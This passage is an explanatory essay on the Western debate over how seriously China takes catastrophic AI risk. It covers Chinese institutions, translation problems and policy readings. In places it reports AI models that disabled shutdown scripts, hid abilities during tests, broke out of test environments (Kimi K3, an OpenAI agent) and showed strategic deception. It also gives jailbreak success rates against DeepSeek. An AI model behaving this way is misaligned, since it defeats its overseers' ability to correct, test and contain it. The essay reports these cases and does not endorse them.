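# The Western debate over how seriously China takes catastrophic AI risk

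## What the dispute is about and who speaks for China

Western governments, AI companies and China specialists disagree about whether the leaders of the People's Republic of China take the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence seriously. The disagreement matters in Washington because a common argument against slowing AI development depends on what Beijing intends. In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Thompson (2026) describes the argument as he often hears it: America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can't slow down unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. The claim that China won't slow down concerns the intentions of a government whose internal debates outsiders mostly cannot see. Thompson reports that many people around the industry defend a strategy based on this claim after admitting that they are not China experts.

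Both main camps could cite statements Beijing made in September 2026. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, had called for a global slowdown in an essay. When reporters asked about it, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Less than two weeks later, the state news agency Xinhua announced in *Urgent* (2026) that China and the United States would hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and open a channel for AI-related incidents.

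People who see a possible partner in Beijing cite the dialogue. They add that Guo's "fearmongering" remark may have been objecting to fear of China more than to fear of AI, since Amodei had also asked Washington to keep advanced chips from China and had warned of the "grave danger" of a Chinese lead. People who see a rival reply that Beijing rejected the proposal that would have required it to give something up and accepted the one that required almost nothing. Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, points out in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026) that neither government agreed to slow anything down.

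The turn was also less sharp than it looks. Guo himself had announced in May that the two governments would hold talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Beijing was willing to discuss AI risk throughout but would not accept a slowdown designed by Americans. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, attributes this to China's wish for an equal say in setting international standards. The two camps can agree on all of this and still disagree about what Chinese leaders fear.

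### Four questions inside "seriously"

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that advanced AI causes mass death or a lasting, large-scale loss of human control, by accident or through misuse. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. Most of the worry is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Catastrophic risk includes a model helping someone make a deadly pathogen, even if it follows its user's instructions perfectly, but not a chatbot spreading political rumours, even if that alarms Chinese officials.

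Saying that a government takes catastrophic AI risk seriously can mean four things: its leaders believe the risk is real, they rank it above other dangers, they are willing to make sacrifices to reduce it, or they are willing to keep an agreement about it. People tend to overestimate how much an answer about one of these reveals about the others.

Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) gives a blunter version, in which Beijing's answer to a rogue AI could be to shut it down, cut off the internet and detain whoever was responsible. An official who thinks this way believes that AI can misbehave, but not that people would fail to stop it, which loss of control in the strict sense requires.

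Rank concerns which of two fears takes priority when they conflict. Chinese scholars and policy advisers often repeat an old Party phrase, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", as Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace notes in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024). Someone who holds that view can also fear losing control of AI, but will fear falling behind the United States more.

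Cheap talk is a statement that a state could make about as easily without meaning it. Better evidence of what a state believes is a costly signal, an act it would be less likely to take if it did not hold the belief the act suggests. Chan (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to climate policy in *How China became climate-pilled*. He argues that worry about energy supplies cannot explain why Beijing is moving away from coal, which China has in abundance, so its policymakers must believe in climate change itself. A similar test for AI needs an act that Beijing would have had no other reason to take. Such acts are hard to find, because many of the rules that might make a model safer also make the model easier for the Party to control.

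Whether Beijing would keep an agreement depends heavily on verification, meaning the ways each side can check on the other. A government that thinks the danger is overblown might still honour a deal if any breach would be noticed, and a government that fears the danger might cheat if it trusted itself with the technology more than it trusted its rival.

The claim that "China won't slow down" is about what China would give up and what agreements it would make. Much of the evidence Westerners quote for or against it, though, concerns whether people in China believe AI could be catastrophic.

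### The Chinese actors and their authority

Western writers attribute the words of very different people to "China" or "Beijing". All the institutions below ultimately answer to the same Party centre, as Lee stresses, but they have different jobs, and the same statement can matter much more coming from one than from another.

Xi Jinping and the Party's central leadership have the final say, so analysts watch for phrases that the leadership adopts from lower-level bodies. In 2021 an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology wrote that AI should always be under human control. Sheehan classes that text as soft law from a single ministry, which did not necessarily reflect the leadership's views. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative used almost the same words in 2023, and he called for human control again on his visit to Washington in September 2026. No one in China could make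 that call with more authority, but it has very little content, and Lee asks whose control Xi means.

The Party's own journals carry less authority than its leader and its formal decisions, but much more than ordinary media. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, published a warning that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. In *Trump on superintelligence*, the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative. jacquesthibs adds that some may take the warning for the journal's own view, and that it contains no call to slow down.

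The Ministry of State Security runs foreign espionage and also guards the regime against political threats at home. Its minister, Chen Yixin, published an essay on AI on the weekend of Amodei's, and Western commentators have leaned on it heavily. Chen lists six risks, which the financial news site 金融界 (2026), in *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战*, reproduces:

- hostile forces using AI fakes and automated accounts against China's political security
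- automated cyberattack, where he names Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber
- espionage and data leaks
- foreign monopolies over AI technology
- strain on social governance and the law
- a changed form of warfare

Chen does not list loss of control separately. His second item overlaps with catastrophic misuse, since he describes attacks that find and chain together software flaws without human help and endanger critical infrastructure. According to China Daily's English account, *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), his remedies include a supervision platform to monitor risks and give early warning, and faster work on AI laws.

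Chen is unlikely to be speaking only for himself, since his essay opens by deferring to Xi's instructions and treats security as the baseline for development (translated in Cowhig 2026). But a security minister can be expected to list the dangers his ministry exists to fight, so the essay is good evidence of how the security apparatus ranks its fears and weaker evidence of how Xi ranks his.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the Party's main internet regulator, can keep a Chinese chatbot off the market, because a company must file its model with the CAC before it can legally launch. Alex Colville explains in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) that the standards the CAC released in March 2025 cover 31 risks and require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and refresh it monthly. Violations of "core socialist values" come first on the list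 of risks. Yet the CAC's latest governance framework also recognises loss of control and AI-assisted biological threats, Lee notes. Either side of the debate can therefore quote the CAC, so it matters whether a quotation comes from a rule that companies must obey or from a framework that describes risks.

The industrial ministries want AI adopted quickly. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state's planning body, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology are central to carrying out the "AI+" initiative. Under it, the government wants adoption of AI agents and new smart devices to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Local officials have their own reasons to build computing centres and show results. The ministries don't divide neatly into those that promote AI and those that regulate it, since the industry ministry also helped issue the rules on labelling AI-generated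 content. The Ministry of Science and Technology is closer to the researchers who worry about frontier AI. It sent a vice minister to Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023, where China signed a joint declaration on frontier risks.

The People's Liberation Army answers to the Party, not to any of these ministries, so outsiders can infer little from a CAC rule about what the armed forces will do. Lee finds little evidence in the military's public doctrine of a group that favors restraint.

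According to Sheehan, executives at Chinese companies are less eager and less able than their American counterparts to shape policy debates. The start-up Zhipu signed a set of international safety commitments in Seoul in 2024, and other Chinese firms later joined a domestic safety pledge. Lee argues that developers' greatest day-to-day fear is a breach of content rules that could put their business at risk.

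Most of the Chinese statements that sound like Western AI safety come from scientists. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, co-signed a 2023 paper warning that unchecked AI could end in the "marginalization or extinction of humanity". Wen Gao co-wrote a 2021 paper on the dangers of AI that improves itself, and as of 2024 he was the only scientist to have led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body. Sheehan argues that senior academics have a stronger voice in policy in China than in the United States. Lee judges that the community concerned with frontier risk has far less institutional authority than the security and industrial bureaucracies. Both can be right, because officials listen to these scientists but make the decisions themselves.

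The lack of open Chinese opposition to rapid AI development is harder to interpret than what any of these speakers say. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, attributes the quiet public discussion of AI in China to control rather than consent. If so, the lack of opposition is poor evidence that officials or citizens are content with rapid development.

### One word for safety and security

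Even a well-placed speaker can be hard to translate, because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security", and an English translator often has to choose one. An official who writes about AI *anquan* need not say whether he means that a model might do harm by itself, that hackers might break into it, or that its output might embarrass the Party.

One sentence from July 2024 has been important in the Western debate. It comes from the decision of the Third Plenum, a meeting at which the Party leadership sets economic and social policy for about five years. In the Party's official English translation, the leaders resolved to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan translates it more directly as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system." Both translations use "safety", which would mean that the Party wants someone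 to check whether AI systems are dangerous, much as regulators check medicines. If the right word is "security" instead, the Party may only want more of the policing of networks, data and content that it already does.

Sheehan tries to work out what the clause means from the surrounding text. It appears in a subsection on public security governance, after food and drug safety and biosafety, while the drafters cover AI-generated content in a separate section. He concludes with confidence that the leaders did not mean content, but had in mind large-scale threats to the public like disasters or epidemics. An analyst interviewed by China Media Project reads the clause the same way. The argument that the clause is not about content control seems strong, but the further inference that it is about loss of control is weaker. The clause directly before it concerns cybersecurity, where *anquan* plainly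 means security, and the Party's follow-up texts support different readings. An official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms, while a *People's Daily* commentary called for research on "frontier safety technology" and for keeping large general-purpose models controllable.

A pledge that 17 Chinese AI companies signed in December 2024 raised the same problem. The signatories promised AI *anquan*, which their English version translated as "safety and security". Scott Singer, also of Carnegie, took the pledge as a sign that Chinese and foreign developers agree on the need for safeguards against catastrophic risks. Colville disagrees, because ten of the 17 companies had also contributed to the CAC standards that put core socialist values first. In his view, those standards are a better guide to what the signatories meant by *anquan*. His evidence shows what the companies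 must do to stay in business, but it doesn't rule out that some of them also had catastrophic risks in mind.

### Three readings

On the partner reading, Chinese leaders share enough fear of losing control of AI to make agreements workable. Singer leans this way, as does Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who has written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." Sheehan saw "mounting evidence" of shared concern in 2024 but still thought binding agreements were unlikely.

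On the rival reading, Beijing uses the language of safety mainly to gain status, time or influence. This view fits best with the thinking of officials who treat AI as a contest with one winner. President Donald Trump says that regulation could let China eclipse America, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said, in Sheehan's paraphrase for Thompson, that "it's all over" if the United States loses AI to China. Both men are talking more about the stakes than about Chinese sincerity, but someone who reasons as they do has little use for Chinese assurances.

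On the different-priorities reading, Beijing's concern is real but ranks below political security and economic growth. Lee holds this view, and Arcesati and Creemers came close to it in 2024 in *Chinese Assessments of AI*, where they found official and scholarly texts preoccupied with threats to the regime and with AI as a source of growth. Colville's view is similar, but he concludes more harshly that some of what Beijing calls safety is unsafe by the standards of freer societies.

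Some prominent people fit none of the three. Amodei wants to restrict China's access to chips because he fears a Chinese lead, and also says that "global pacing will require cooperation with China".

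## The case that China fears loss of control and can be a partner

Westerners who see a possible partner in Beijing seldom ask anyone to trust it. Their argument rests on self-interest, and in its strongest form it has four premises:

1. If AI systems escaped human control, China would suffer as well as the United States, whichever country had built them.
2. Influential people in China understand this.
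3. Their concern reaches the officials who make policy.
4. Rival governments have cooperated before on dangers that threatened both.

If all four hold, Chinese leaders have their own reasons to reduce the risk of losing control. An agreement that served those interests could work without much trust on either side.

Christina Knight and Scott Singer draw on all four premises in their *Foreign Affairs* essay *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026). They want Washington and Beijing to compare methods for testing models and building safeguards, while each keeps its specific tactics and the inner workings of its models secret. They say this wouldn't mean slowing innovation. Even if their argument is right, then, it shows only that the United States can race and cooperate at the same time, and doesn't refute the claim that China won't slow down.

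### Shared dangers and old precedents

Knight and Singer open with the dangers of an engineered pathogen, an autonomous attack on a power grid or hospital network, and deepfakes that erode public trust. In each case a person misuses AI. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, has a similar emphasis. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) starts with terrorists, accidental military escalation and market crashes. He turns to a misaligned system, which pursues aims its creators did not intend, only when "looking further ahead".

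A partnership against misuse is easier to justify than one against loss of control. Neither government wants terrorists to have a new pathogen, and officials can understand that danger without knowing how AI systems behave. But officials who regard AI as governable may doubt that humans could ever lose control of it.

Knight and Singer cite two precedents. During the Cold War, American scientists shared information with the Soviet Union about technologies to prevent unauthorised nuclear use. The second precedent is from China, where the scientist He Jiankui revealed in 2018 that he had secretly altered the DNA of twin babies to try to protect them from HIV. Beijing hailed the work at first, then punished him after an international outcry. It later outlawed unauthorised editing of genes that children inherit and set up a national ethics committee. Many of China's rules in this field now match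 European and North American ones, "at least on paper".

No government in either case gave up something it needed to keep pace with its rival. A safeguard against unauthorised launch does not shrink the arsenal, and no Chinese strategic programme depended on gene-edited babies. The precedents are good evidence that rivals can cooperate on safety measures, but much weaker evidence that China would accept limits on a technology it considers vital to its growth and security.

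Sullivan also acknowledges that cooperation is difficult, because inspectors can count missiles but not algorithms, and the same AI model can have both scientific and military uses. Even the 2024 joint statement that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate. He takes the statement as proof that the two countries can manage risks while competing, and the long negotiation as a reason to start early.

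### Alarm among Chinese experts

Much of the evidence that influential Chinese people fear loss of control comes from their public statements. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) compiles statements by leading scientists, officials and policy experts in both countries. In one, computer scientists at Peking University wrote that the "default result" of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly makes itself more capable, "will inevitably be catastrophic". In another, a state standards committee told providers of generative AI to be cautious with models that can deceive humans, copy themselves or modify themselves. American experts and politicians described similar dangers.

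Wasil and Durgin collected statements by searching for Chinese terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment", and they focused on statements that acknowledged extreme risks. They did not try to establish how many experts disagree, and they attribute the existential worries to an "influential minority". Their collection refutes the claim that people in China don't discuss such risks, but it doesn't show whether the worried scientists are typical.

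A later comparison by Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, avoids some of this problem. They analyzed 44 government and corporate documents from the two countries line by line, leaving out international declarations because they wanted to know what each side tells its own people. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. But the agreement they highlight concerns matters like transparency and reliability, which a government can care about without considering that an AI might escape human control.

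The essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* gives a good reason to think that most of the alarmed scientists are not performing for foreigners. Most of its sources are in Chinese and on local platforms, and many are speeches to Chinese audiences that nobody promoted in English. The essay allows that some experts may speak up in order to join a global class of farsighted visionaries. It also checks whether the scientists' institutions put resources into safety, and finds that some do more than others. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause on the largest models, yet his academy has produced little safety research. Zhou Bowen, who directs the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, says that safety and capability should advance at the same rate, and his laboratory does some of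 the best Chinese work on testing for dangerous capabilities.

Jack Clark also drew on that laboratory's work when he remarked that China cares about the same risks. He was writing about its study of roughly 20 Chinese and Western models. According to the newsletter Import AI, the findings resembled those of Western laboratories. Knight and Singer cite what appears to be the same study, in which researchers found biological and chemical risks in most of the models and warning signs of strategic deception in several.

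Western advocates of cooperation also know many of these scientists personally through Track II dialogues, in which experts from two countries talk without formally representing their governments. Chinese and Western groups have held about a dozen such meetings since 2023, including some that officials attended in a private capacity, according to the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026). In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University writes that participants in these dialogues discuss loss of control, cyber threats, biological risks and even terminology, and that many on both sides have similar worries about where AI is going.

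The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, have produced the most specific statements. In 2023 the participants called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They also recommended "red lines", with immediate shutdown required for any system that crossed them. At their Beijing meeting in 2024 they proposed particular red lines, including, according to Siddiqui and colleagues, autonomous replication and deception of regulators. Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua, and the Western scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio signed a 2024 statement that unsafe AI could pose "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes".

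People who attend a dialogue on AI catastrophe are likely to be worried about it already, so they are a poor sample of Chinese opinion. None of the signatories can commit Beijing to anything. Still, prominent professors at state universities would probably not keep signing such statements if the authorities strongly objected, so the signatures are some evidence of official tolerance.

Western visitors may also hear their own concerns reflected back. Three American policy researchers went to China in spring 2026 to make what *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) calls "the American case" on loss of control, so what they heard was partly a response to their own agenda. That June, *WIRED* reported on experts who feared that competition without cooperation could lead to a cybersecurity catastrophe for both countries. The report's warning that AI "doesn't need a Chernobyl moment",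 quoted in Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026), came from a scientist at MIT.

### Counting safety papers

Concordia AI is a Beijing-based group that studies and promotes AI safety. According to Thorbecke, its 2026 report found that China's monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60% from June 2025 to April 2026. In its spring 2024 report, *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia counted nearly 15 papers a month over the previous half-year, a substantial portion of them written by 11 research groups.

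The count depends on which papers Concordia regards as frontier safety. In 2024 the category ranged from methods for making a model forget what it has learned to tests for "power-seeking" behaviour, so the total could rise without a similar rise in work on loss of control. The 60% figure also doesn't show whether safety research grew faster than Chinese AI research in general. Although it doesn't show what officials think either, it does suggest that more Chinese researchers can build careers on the subject, which would be hard if universities and state laboratories thought it worthless.

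Concordia supplies figures for this debate and also takes part in it. It has hosted its own safety forum at China's annual World AI Conference and runs a platform that monitors the risks of new models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists as contributors Kwan Yee Ng, who works at Concordia, and Singer, who convenes Track II dialogues. People who organise exchanges have an interest in believing that exchanges are worthwhile, and a group based in Beijing has to stay on workable terms with the authorities there.

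But some of Concordia AI's findings are unflattering to China. Only five of the ten leading Chinese developers reported safety test results alongside any release over the past year. In May 2026 Concordia's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety "stagnates". An organisation trying only to reassure foreigners would have little reason to publish either result.

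### Three versions of the governance framework

For evidence that the concern has reached the state, people who favour cooperation can point to the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI, has issued a version every September since 2024 under the guidance of the CAC, the internet regulator. The language on loss of control has become stronger each time:

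- **2024:** the drafters could not rule out that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and compete with humans for control.
- **2025:** they added that AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before doing these things, and they made "preventing loss of control" a governing principle, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times.
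- **2026:** they wrote that AI already shows a "self-accelerating trend", with models improving themselves, and that whether it will outrun human foresight and control calls for vigilance.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes as present some of the danger that the first version placed in the future. A box on unexpected behaviour describes industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts to keep working and models that hid their abilities when they detected a test. It also mentions a model that broke out of its test environment and entered real systems outside, which matches what an OpenAI agent did to the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

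In the 2025 version, the drafters also recommended "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations, and said that humans should keep the final decision at critical stages. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) notes that the contributors included leading laboratories, universities, government-linked technical bodies and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. The framework is therefore better evidence of official thinking than an open letter from a few professors.

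The framework would be weaker evidence if it were written mainly for foreigners. Thorbecke writes in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) that the 2026 version, which also came out in English, was "clearly aimed for Western audiences". But the two earlier versions also had official English translations, and Sheehan and Singer concluded that the 2025 text was mainly for a domestic audience. The CAC had presented it at China's annual cybersecurity week rather than at the UN General Assembly the following week, and Chinese standards bodies had quickly used the 2024 version to plan new standards. TC260 released the 2026 version at the same domestic event, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework therefore seems more likely to be meant mainly for a domestic audience, although officials may have been glad to have the 2026 version ready before Xi's trip to Washington.

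A larger problem for the partner reading is that companies don't have to obey the framework. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a Chinese law scholar, calls it a benchmark that regulators may follow. Loss of control is also only one of the nearly thirty risks covered in the 2025 version. In the 2026 version, the drafters describe AI innovation as the "first task" and list foreign export controls among the risks to AI safety. Quoting only the sentences about AI escaping human control makes the framework sound more like a Western safety manifesto than it is.

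### From the scientists' fear to the state's policy

The weakest premise is that the experts' concern changes what the state does. Officials can adopt scientists' vocabulary without adopting their priorities, and several documents suggest they have done so.

*AI Safety in China #24*, an issue of Concordia's own newsletter, describes a safety report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level abilities, could bring loss of control. But the think tank made this a medium-to-low priority for governance because it judged the danger unlikely in the near term. According to *AI Safety in China #23*, the clause on AI added to China's revised Cybersecurity Law created no new legal requirements, and new guidelines for AI emergencies mentioned frontier risks only briefly. TC260's 2024 framework has led to binding rules, but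 the first to take effect included rules on labelling AI-generated content, which reflect the Party's older worry about content.

Knight and Singer cite US government research in which common techniques for getting round safeguards drew harmful responses from DeepSeek's models 94% of the time, against 8% for comparable American ones. China also lacks America's network of companies, outside evaluators and government testers. These gaps show how little the Chinese government's worry has so far led it to require of developers, though they don't prove indifference, since a worried government may lack the means to do more. Knight and Singer themselves say that talk about AI risk is still more common in China than concrete action.

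Those who favour cooperation reply that influence in China takes time and often begins with experts. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, an essay in AI Frontiers, draws on Sheehan's research into how academics, journalists and company researchers follow foreign debates and feed them into regulation. Its author, who studied more than 60 Chinese media sources, thinks the state has no coherent story about transformative AI, and that this leaves room for foreign ideas. Some of the scientists now hold official roles. Zhou Bowen chairs a working group whose vice-chairs include officials from the national computer emergency centre and a Ministry of Public Security research institute. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" at the group's first meeting in March 2026. Days later TC260 published six priorities for the year,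 which included agent safety and guardrails but did not mention loss of control by name.

Rules for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, are the best support for this reply. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines that require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour. The guidelines name "operational loss of control" as a risk and say that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. A developer who built reliable ways to interrupt an agent that was deleting the wrong files would have made some progress against the danger of an agent that nobody can stop, though that danger is far more serious.

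Brian Tse, Concordia's founder, offered a different defence in *Time* in August 2025, arguing that Chinese leaders treat safety as a condition for moving fast. He quoted Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, one of the Party's top seven leaders, who had said at Davos that nobody can press the accelerator with confidence unless the brakes are under control. The stronger language since then, from Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026 to the *Qiushi* article in November, fits Tse's account. So does continued rapid development, since he sees safety as allowing faster progress.

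The think tank ranked loss of control low because it seemed remote, but it may seem less remote as Chinese models improve. In August 2026 Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, got round the restrictions of a British test environment. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, has wondered whether Chinese AI is advanced enough yet to face the risks that American companies debate. He said that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could feel the risks too, though he acknowledged the need for balance.

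Knight and Singer can accept much of this because they ask little of Beijing. A government that gives loss of control a medium-to-low priority could still compare testing methods with the Americans, since it would give up almost nothing by doing so. Beijing would accept a slowdown only if it feared losing control of AI more than falling behind, and neither the framework nor the dialogues provide good evidence that it does.

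## The case that China is a rival using safety language for advantage

The rival reading could be right even if Chinese leaders worry about AI risk. Its more careful defenders say Beijing would talk about safety whether or not it was afraid, because the talk brings other benefits. If so, outsiders can't tell from the talk what China would give up for safety.

Chris McGuire makes the strongest version of the argument in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written shortly before the May 2026 Beijing summit. McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council, accepts that the two countries will eventually have to cooperate to keep dangerous AI from terrorists. But he thinks Beijing worries more about falling further behind the United States. He concludes that Beijing will use safety talks to seek technology, refuse any limit that would stop it catching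 up, and probably break such a limit if it signed one.

McGuire also argues that American and Soviet nuclear talks achieved nothing of substance until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Nine months later, the two governments agreed on a hotline and a partial test ban. He says that Chinese leaders have never had a comparable scare, and that Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. But the Soviet Union was still a rival of the United States in 1963. If McGuire is right about the crisis, a rival will accept limits once it is frightened enough, so even people who see China as a rival have to consider how frightened its leaders are.

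Politicians tend to base their case on a broader distrust of China. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that he was "not sure that China is a trustworthy partner" and expected AI talks to involve theft of intellectual property. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, said of a trade truce that "often what we find with China is they don't live up to their commitments", according to the data company Kharon. Others care mainly about who wins. Treasury Secretary Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead. Two days later, Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called America the "superhero" and China the "supervillain". Both remarks appear in *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office.

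In *Xi Comes to Washington*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Harding (2026) argued that Washington should judge the September summit by what China did afterwards. He doubted that guardrails nobody could enforce or verify would "meaningfully constrain Chinese behavior". He cited the promises of the May summit, after which Chinese soybean purchases were slow and a Boeing deal was reportedly falling apart. That record is a reason to want verification, but it is weaker evidence about AI risk, because buying soybeans doesn't protect China from anything its leaders fear.

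Critics suggest that Beijing could gain four things by using safety language: standing among developing countries, a slower or more isolated United States, looser export controls, and respectability for censorship. The evidence is much stronger for some of these than for others.

### Standing among developing countries

Xi launched the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at a forum for the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. The text called for human control of AI and asked states that supply AI abroad to "respect other countries' national sovereignty", according to The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. In July 2025 Beijing released a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which promised to help developing countries in "truly accessing and utilizing AI". That month Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI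 Cooperation Organization (WAICO) and warned of an AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*.

Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026, and nine more joined within about a month. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes that the organization is based in Shanghai and operates outside the UN system. Its stated aim is AI that is beneficial, safe and fair. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the launch and called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

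Critics see China's AI diplomacy as a campaign for influence. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes a strategy of courting the Global South and using its weight to set international rules. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, calls WAICO an attempt to compete with Washington on governance and a way to push developing countries to adopt Chinese AI products. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, argue that Beijing gains diplomatically even if its engagement has been "more performative than substantive".

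Chinese sources supply some of the best evidence for this motive. The case that China is a partner relies on the CAC's safety framework, but the 2025 version came with an official expert commentary that described a commercial benefit. According to the commentary, which Alex Colville quotes in a second China Media Project article, the framework helps to "gain international trust in safety and compliance" and so lays the foundation for Chinese AI to expand globally. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), published in the state-run *Global Times*, begins its account of China's governance role with the Kimi K3 model, patents and chips, and discusses safety later.

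Beijing clearly wants the standing, but most of what it offers developing countries is access to AI. In his speech at the Shanghai conference, Xi promised 5,000 training places and help in closing the "AI and digital divides". Governments that join WAICO for cheap models and training have no obvious need to hear about machines escaping human control, so the wish to please them doesn't explain why Xi raised the subject. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group suggests in the DigiChina forum that the safety language is meant for another audience. She argues that as Chinese models approach the frontier, Beijing needs to show people such as the signatories of a 2025 call for AI "red lines" that it shares their concerns.

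### Slowing or dividing the United States

A more serious accusation is that Beijing encourages American fear of AI to slow American companies. It became prominent in late April 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders held a discussion on AI's dangers and invited two Chinese experts, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, to join by video. Bessent objected that the real threat to safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard", according to Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi, scientists from the two countries could do the same (Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026)).

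Others went much further than Bessent. According to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*, Beijing "appears to be orchestrating" a campaign against American data centres through Sanders. In The Daily Wire's *Bernie Sanders partners with China in anti-AI crusade*, Joe Lonsdale said that China was "desperate to use the left" to set America back. Lonsdale co-founded the defence contractor Palantir and has a commercial interest in fast AI development.

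Proving the accusation would require evidence of money, instructions or covert accounts linking Beijing to the Americans who oppose data centres, and the panel provides none. Zeng said that nobody yet knows how to keep superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, from causing a catastrophe, and he had already joined a call to stop its development. Xue called it "inaccurate" to say that the two countries are in an AI race and proposed that their scientists work together on safety standards. Neither asked the United States to stop alone. Xue's argument does suit Beijing, since Americans who stop believing in a race have less reason to keep chips from China, but he made it in public at a senator's invitation.

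China's response to Amodei's essay in September is also evidence against the view that it mainly wants to slow American companies. A government with that aim could have praised Amodei's call for a slowdown and rejected only his demand for chip controls. Instead, the foreign ministry complained of fearmongering and the *Global Times* called his remarks a "Cold War playbook", as ABC News reported. This is only modest evidence, because a global slowdown would have constrained China too.

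A more plausible version of the argument is that Beijing wants to divide the United States from its partners. WAICO gives governments that dislike American terms an alternative, but its overlap with American-led groups doesn't force any government to choose between them. The State Department drafted a letter telling 35 governments that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing", though it hadn't been sent when The Next Web reported on it in August 2026. The draft didn't name China or WAICO, but if Washington sends such a letter and countries split into camps, both Washington and Beijing will have contributed to the split.

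### Loosening export controls

American restrictions on advanced chips are a large obstacle to Chinese AI companies, so Beijing has a strong reason to bring them up whenever it can. McGuire's main evidence that it uses safety talks to do this is a May 2024 meeting in Geneva, where the two governments discussed AI. By his account, the United States sent technical experts who explained the greatest shared risks, and China sent diplomats who complained about the chip controls.

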